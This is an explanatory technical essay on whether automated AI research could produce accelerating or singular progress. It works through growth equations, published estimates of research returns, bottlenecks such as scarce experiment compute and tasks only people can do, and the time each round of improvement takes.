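dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI models do all the research on it, each about as well as a human researcher. The amount of research labour then depends on how many chips the company has (C) and how efficiently the software uses them:

L = C·A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C·A in place of L gives

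dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, this is the growth equation with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when

λ > β

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides that rate by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up, and Good's fourth step is true, if and only if λ is greater than β.

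Sources use the letter r for two different quantities. Most of the literature on AI software uses it for the returns to research, λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, called p above. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so "r is above 1" means the same thing under either definition. Their values generally differ, though. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, for example, λ/β is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

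*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a rule for the speed of the loop. If research needs only labour, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to three values of β, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
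|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r = λ/β | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 81% | 93% | 111% |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 6.4 months | 31 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 4.7 years | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| Singularity in the equation | after 5.3 years | after 14.9 years | none |

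At a steady pace, ten doublings would take ten years. In the middle column the loop sustains itself, but this would be hard to notice for the first few years because the second doubling is less than a month shorter than the first. In the last column the loop fails the test, but software becomes a thousand times as efficient in under 17 years.

A loop that can't sustain itself can also amplify growth from outside. If the company keeps buying chips, software in the last column eventually improves four times as fast as the chip stock grows (the ratio is λ/(β − λ)). If human researchers did the work instead and their numbers grew as fast as the chip stock, software would improve at only 0.8 times that rate. So progress could get much faster after automation even with r below 1, though it would slow again once the company stopped adding chips.

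The substitution L = C·A makes Forethought's condition easier to meet because it leaves out the chips that experiments need. If labour accounts for only a share α of research effort, the condition becomes λα > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, labour's share would have to be more than half.

Counting only efficiency in A is a conservative assumption. The AI researchers in the equation become more numerous but no smarter, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, since a company could also choose to work on intelligence. Tadepalli builds a model with two routes for feedback, one through efficiency and one through capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Greater efficiency is like population growth among automated researchers, while greater capability lets them take over work that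 had still needed people, which running more copies would not do.

### Measured returns in AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r by comparing the past growth of AI software with that of research effort. They concluded that returns could well be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Their estimates also imply that ideas in AI software get harder to find, as they do in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past algorithmic progress would not have sustained itself without AI labour to turn better software into more research.

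Forethought's later report, which Davidson co-wrote, adjusts the evidence to account for the need for chips and for AI researchers also getting smarter. It puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimates a chance of about 60 percent that progress would speed up after full automation.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Using these estimates, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

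But r can't stay above 1 forever, because software can only get so efficient. Forethought guesses that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (20 to 53 doublings) above the efficiency of software when research is first fully automated. It assumes that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress accelerates for between three and nine doublings and then slows.

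Forethought also simulated how much AI progress would happen in a year. Each simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and then speeds up or slows down depending on r. More than three years of overall AI progress happened in one year in about 60 percent of the simulations, and more than ten years of progress in about 20 percent.

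These results provide very little evidence about self-sustaining acceleration, because nearly all of the effect comes from the first jump. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A sixfold jump in the pace of software progress, if it held steady, would produce that in one year. Forethought's spread of guesses for the jump implies about a 60 percent chance that it is at least sixfold, and about a 17 percent chance that it is at least the twentyfold needed for ten years of overall progress. Someone who is sure that r is below 1 could still expect a very fast year if progress slows only gently after the jump.

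### Why past data can't settle r

Central estimates of r are mostly a little above 1, but they are very uncertain, and a small error in either growth rate can move an estimate below 1.

Research effort is hard to measure. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. Many language models use residual connections, for example, which came from image recognition. Counting the staff and chips of the leading companies leaves out university research, which companies also use. University research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

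The rate of progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold for pre-training the largest models to tenfold for AI software as a whole. If effort triples every year, these estimates imply values of r from 0.8 to 2.1.

Labour and computing power have also grown together, so the record doesn't show which of them produced the results. One attempt to separate their effects used changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. The answer could reverse the conclusion about whether automated research can sustain its own acceleration. If computing power accounted for two-thirds of research effort, only the remaining third would respond to extra AI labour, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

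Even a perfect measurement of r wouldn't give the speed of the loop. Steady past growth identifies the ratio of λ to β, but how much each doubling shortens depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last. If they are 0.12 and 0.1, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 99 percent as long and the acceleration is barely noticeable.

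The most basic problem is that automation would take research far outside the range of past experience. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI models reach expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands of people. The Jones equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Nobody could have tested this, and it is surely false. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some improvements have to wait for the results of others.

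Trammell therefore adds a second ceiling to the model, the amount of research effort that people or machines can usefully divide up and recombine at one time. Tools such as teams of coordinated AI agents raise this ceiling, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later.
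- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it.

In Trammell's model, a past r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion from software alone, but a past r above 1 would leave the question open, because a small human workforce would never have come near the ceiling. Trammell still expects an explosion, and notes that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge. But copies also tend to share blind spots, which makes a thousand of them less useful than a thousand different researchers.

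Experiments could provide better evidence than the historical record. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to assign researchers and computing power to teams at random. Because that would be expensive, they suggest a survey as a substitute, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

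### Linked fields and the economic loop

The loop described so far involves only software. Better AI can also help design better chips, which can run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general condition for acceleration in a network of research fields that all feed into one another. Such a network can accelerate even if it includes a field that would slow down on its own.

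A simplified example with two fields shows how little the second one may need to contribute. Suppose AI does all the software research, with r at 0.8, so that the software loop would fade if left alone. AI also does 5 percent of the work in chip research, where Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistors give an r of about 5. A sustained 1 percent rise in AI labour then leads to

- 0.8 percent better software, and
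- 5 × 0.05, or 0.25, percent better chips.

Both increase the amount of AI labour, by 1.05 percent in total. That is slightly more than the rise that started the loop, so growth accelerates.

The example's result could easily change. If r for chips were 2.5, as it could be for a measure other than transistor count, the total would be 0.925 and the loop would fade. The example also assumes that the 95 percent of chip research done by humans doesn't hold back the rest, and that better chips reach the AI researchers at no cost.

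Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop to the technological one. More capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other fields lead to a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks that remain hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

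The six-year figure depends on the simulation's assumption that software research is fully automated. The more useful result is that little automation is needed elsewhere. Forecasters who look only for robot-run chip factories, or only at r for software, could miss a network that has already passed the threshold.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress, assuming AI has fully automated the work in that loop.

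| Loop | Chance that it could sustain acceleration by itself |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 50% |
| Better chip designs | about 65% |
| More chip factories | about 80% |

The slowest feedback loops are the most likely to sustain acceleration. A company can use improved software almost at once, while a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture. Building more factories is the most likely to sustain it because a second factory doesn't require a new idea, so the rising difficulty of finding new ideas matters much less.

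The economic loop already operates inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this revenue is growing about threefold a year. But investors still fund most of the companies' spending, so for now the loop depends largely on what they expect AI to earn. If those expectations fell, the loop could weaken quickly, even if the models kept improving.

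### How strong the loop is now

Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include one of the same economists, ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is already enough. They measure AI ability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index and break the software loop into three links:

1. *From research effort to efficiency.* Effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 percent rise in effort eventually gives a 1 percent rise in efficiency. This is r, with a value of 1.
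2. *From efficiency to ability.* Better algorithms should help a model about as much as an equal increase in training compute. On past data, each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the index, so one point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency.
3. *From ability to research effort.* Nobody has measured this link directly.

The first two links determine how strong the third must be. One more point of ability takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which in turn takes about 15 percent more research effort. If each point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, that gain is enough to produce the next point, and the loop sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the loop would have sustained itself only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

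To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent along with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff using another recent model, Mythos Preview, reported getting about four times as much done. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the total gain would have been about ninefold.

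Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. They also think 9 percent is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research. METR's surveys of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is no more reliable than the estimates of r behind it. The table varies only the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency, using the range that Cunningham and colleagues report.

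| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough to sustain acceleration. But this pairs the most optimistic figure for progress with a survey result that is probably inflated. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is therefore more likely than not still too weak to sustain acceleration, but revising a single growth rate could reverse that conclusion.

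The gain per point also appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points doesn't show this. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same pattern would give 9 percent. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that AI companies have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Both papers came out in September, before the latest models.

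AI could pass the threshold without its progress speeding up in every skill, because the loop depends only on the skills that improve AI software, such as writing and testing code. Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration in these skills more likely in the near term than acceleration in all skills, because a computer can check the results. The index covers a broader mix of abilities, so it could understate how strongly research skills feed back into AI progress.

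AI companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by disclosing what share of their research spending goes to running AI models, as opposed to paying staff or running experiments. Outsiders have almost no figures for this. Cunningham and colleagues need the share to calculate both the growth of research effort and the effect of better models on it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report it.

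## Bottlenecks in automated research

The condition that λ exceeds β applies once AI does all of the research. Until then, the work that people still do can limit how fast research goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing code and analysing results and 10 spent deciding what to test. If AI makes the coding and analysis instant, the project still takes 10 days, so research is at most 10 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI makes the coding and analysis only ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3, and further progress on those tasks can't double that.

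Jones (2026) gives a similar example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can very quickly invert a matrix, a standard calculation in science, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Treating research as a fixed sequence of steps overstates the bottlenecks, because researchers can change how they work. If coding takes almost no time, a team can test ten ideas instead of spending days choosing the best one. How much this helps depends on how well one kind of work can replace another.

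### The ceiling on research output

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay. If companies then use twice as much of it per researcher, σ is 1, and if they use more than that, σ is above 1. If they keep the same mix because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, σ is 0. When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, however plentiful the other becomes.

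Tadepalli applies this idea to the tasks that make up AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by no more than

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| σ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| σ = 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

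When σ is 0, the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.61 and AI does half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6. People move from the tasks AI has taken over to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets twice as many people, which doubles output. Output then roughly triples because plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work.

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation in the whole economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling for 90 percent of tasks would be about 760,000. The formula therefore explains how a bottleneck works, but researchers can't yet use it to predict how severe the bottleneck will be.

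### Two conditions for acceleration

AI labour is never unlimited, so actual research output stays below the ceiling. This table shows how many times faster research becomes with different amounts of AI labour, using Tadepalli's full formula with σ = 0.61.

| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
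| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

If AI learns to do more tasks but the supply of AI labour stays at 10 times the human staff, research becomes at most 11 times faster, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. If AI labour grows but AI can still do only half the tasks, the speedup stays below 6 times.

For progress to keep accelerating on fixed numbers of chips and people, AI must therefore need less computation for each task (efficiency) and become able to do more of the tasks (capability). Tadepalli writes the two conditions as

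- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The efficiency condition is the same as after full automation, except that η allows efficiency and technology to grow at different rates. The capability condition is harder to meet when σ is low, because the remaining human tasks then hold research back more.

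Tadepalli tests each condition by calculating a return, which must be above 1 for the condition to hold. The efficiency return is the returns to research, r, with efficiency as the metric. The capability return is the same measure for the ceiling. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how widely the inputs were allowed to vary. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

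The efficiency return is very uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. Tadepalli's weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the growth in research staff. Research accelerated in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The capability return looks safer, but it rests on a long chain of assumptions:

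1. The length of task that AI models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, by METR's measurements.
2. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work, based on how long people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks.
3. Better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in task length, and larger training runs for the rest.

Together these imply that better software alone takes over about 69 percent of the remaining human work in AI research each year. The 60 percent figure comes from only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers it to 30 percent and lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has a similar effect. Either change alone leaves the return above 1, but making both reduces it to about 0.5.

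METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much of a researcher's work is deciding what the goal should be. If such work is harder for AI than its length suggests, the estimated capability return is too high. On the other hand, Tadepalli's model could miss a major source of acceleration, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task.

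### Weak links in past automation

Earlier machines also improved very quickly at some tasks while people kept doing others. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slowly improving tasks "weak links" and estimate how much these tasks held back the American economy. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, based on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines.

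The small share of the economy's income that goes to computers is one sign that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. But computing power became cheaper faster than businesses found uses for it, so computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, about 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines at a fixed set of tasks soon brings little benefit, because the remaining tasks become the constraint.

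The 87 percent figure depends on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. Changing σ has less effect, since more than half of productivity growth would have been lost even with σ at 0.1.

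Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of making some of today's work infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, and unlimited free software would raise total output by about 2 percent if σ were 0.5. Half of all paid work accounts for about a third of the economy. If AI did that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, by half at 0.5 and more than threefold at 0.75. This calculation assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. In Tadepalli's model they move to the remaining tasks, which is partly why its ceilings are much higher.

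Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, because each weak link matters only until a machine can do that task. Jones and Tonetti's simulations support this in principle. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are automated.

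The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve those tasks in about 40 years. Tadepalli's figure of 69 percent would halve the remaining tasks in about seven months. AI research could plausibly be automated much faster than the economy as a whole, since nearly all of it happens on computers. But Tadepalli's rate comes from test tasks and Jones and Tonetti's from a chatbot's judgement of real workplaces, so neither directly measures how quickly AI is taking over research.

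Some tasks might also never be automated. If AI could never do 5 percent of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula caps the speedup at about 70 times with σ at 0.3 and about 2,200 times with σ at 0.61. Acceleration would eventually stop, but research might by then be far faster than it is now.

### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI could do every research task, it might not have enough chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out those that run their experiments, so a company could meet both of the model's conditions and still be unable to run enough experiments.

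High-quality data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a possible bottleneck, but they cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same data. Computing power for experiments has received more study.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for training. They examined how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

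The simpler of the two estimates counts all research computing power equally. As computing power became cheaper, companies used so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58. At that value, labour and computing power would be easy to substitute for each other, so AI labour could replace much of the missing computing power.

The other version counts large experiments, close in size to a company's biggest training runs. As those runs grew, each large experiment needed more computing power, and its cost rose faster than wages even though computing became cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra large experiments.

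| Data used | σ, all computing power | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the version with σ above 1, the usual condition for acceleration applies. In the version with σ below 1, software progress can accelerate indefinitely on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

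Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Josh You estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but a change over time could make both results wrong.

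The assumption is especially damaging to the estimate for large experiments because it fixes their number in advance, so the data can't show what happens when a company can run more or fewer of them. But the simpler version has problems too. If only total computing power mattered, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, yet it changed it completely. The simpler result also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and a different method puts it slightly below 1.

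### Can smaller experiments replace large ones?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts values of σ into limits on how much faster AI software could improve. This table extends the calculation to limited amounts of labour. It holds computing power fixed and gives labour and computing power equal weight.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
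|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 320 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is between 0.83 and 1. Studies of manufacturing usually cover periods in which the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while automated research could increase labour many thousandfold. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around the more plentiful input.

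These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a higher one. Forethought's range comes largely from a judgement that a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. That judgement is based partly on discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, and someone who doubts it has little reason to accept the range.

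A more specific reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Critics answer that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the largest ones. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those tests, because they make the largest models more capable too.

Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ of 0, because at that value extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period.

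Better researchers could also get more from each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, designing cleaner tests and stopping failures early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. The median answer was six times. Studies of manufacturing miss this kind of gain because they measure the effect of more workers. The gain from better researchers may also run out. Once AI chooses and designs every experiment about as well as possible, progress again depends on how many experiments it can run, and later ideas may take more experiments to find.

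Extrapolation from small models has a similar limit. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Such a fixed gain raises the ceiling once, but Whitfill and Wu show that it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. For acceleration to continue, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from ever smaller experiments.

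Some improvements are also hard to see in small models. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of the model's size. The rest came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, so a single small test could give a badly wrong estimate of their value. But Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern by extrapolating to larger models, so a series of tests at different sizes can reveal at least some of the gains that one small test would miss.

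AI companies may also find improvements that need few large experiments, such as better training data or better tools for an existing model. Forethought argues that the bottleneck argument holds only if every such route fails. That makes a complete halt unlikely, but these routes could still be slower than the methods companies use now.

Taking these bottlenecks into account, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could, in less than a year, match the gains from using at least 100,000 times as much training compute. A smaller acceleration is more compatible with a shortage of chips. If σ is 0.83, a thousandfold increase in research labour would still make software progress about ten times faster, though no amount of labour could make it more than 32 times faster.

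## The time each round of improvement takes

The condition that λ exceeds β comes from a continuous equation, in which every improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because a company has to find a better method, build it into a new model and start using that model before the improvement can speed up its research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics, and shows that it largely determines whether growth can reach infinity by a finite date.

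Audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone. The volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice, so a continuous equation describes it well enough. A round of AI development can take months or years, so a model of it needs to include the delay.

### Rounds of fixed length

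Suppose each round takes three months and squares the level of a technology.

| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | a 78-digit number |

This growth is absurdly fast, but the level is finite at every date, because only so many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any other gain per round, however large. A singularity therefore needs rounds that get shorter, and Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

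- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement don't always fit into a finite time, even if each round is shorter than the last. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a million rounds take only about 14 years, but the total grows without limit as rounds are added. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

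The second condition is easier to meet, since adding the same amount every round is enough. It fails if the gains shrink too fast, as in the earlier counterexample to Good's argument. Both conditions must hold, so even huge gains can't make up for rounds that stay too long.

A forecaster who tracks only doubling times could miss this. In the table, the level doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from three months to 11 days within a year and keeps halving with each round, but there is no singularity.

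### Solomonoff's example

Ord's illustration of shortening rounds goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the work of designing faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

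But a new chip takes time to manufacture, however fast its designers think. The last row of this table repeats the example with a minimum of three months per round.

| Doublings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with the start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| Years taken, no floor | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 3.996 | just under 4 |
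| Years taken, three-month floor | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 7.75 |

The two versions are identical for the first three and three-quarter years. Without the floor, computers become a million times as fast as they were at the start two minutes before the end of year 4. With the floor, they are 32 times as fast at that point, and their speed then grows exponentially, 16-fold a year.

The series is a later simplification of Solomonoff's argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the argument to Solomonoff but quotes it from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations in which the cost of computing halved every four years with only human researchers, and faster as AI researchers joined them.

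In Solomonoff's equations, the date of the singularity depended on the yearly budget for AI. If that budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community had, the equations reached infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, but he thought growth of at least 100-fold in the 11 years was very likely.

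### Between exponential and singular growth

Even continuous equations allow some super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity, as in Ord's example

dA/dt = A·log A

If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, so it doubles only when A reaches the square of its earlier value. Under dA/dt = A², the percentage growth rate doubles every time A doubles. Ord suggests that the first equation could describe a growing population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number.

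In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved several equations close to the boundary. In the table, each starts at 1 with the same growth rate. Moravec added 1 to the logarithm so that growth could start from 1.

| dA/dt | Year 0.5 | Year 0.9 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| A(1 + log A) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 595 | 194 million |
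| A² (hyperbolic) | 2 | 10 | infinite | | |
| A(1 + log A)² | 2.7 | 8,100 | infinite | | |

In continuous equations, squaring one slowly growing factor is enough to bring the singularity back, so only a narrow range of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Ord thinks that harder ideas or duplicated work could easily push growth out of this range.

If each round of improvement has a minimum length, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, but it is still super-exponential for as long as the percentage gain per round keeps rising. Ord regards this as the default kind of super-exponential growth. Rising gains are a demanding requirement, though. In Solomonoff's example, every round brings the same doubling, so growth becomes exponential once the rounds reach their minimum length.

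### How short can a round get?

The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length.

| What improves | Length of a round | What limits how short it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software (the instructions and tools around a fixed model) | Seconds or more | Running the agent to test each change |
| The model itself | About 3 months for training alone | Calculations that must run in order |
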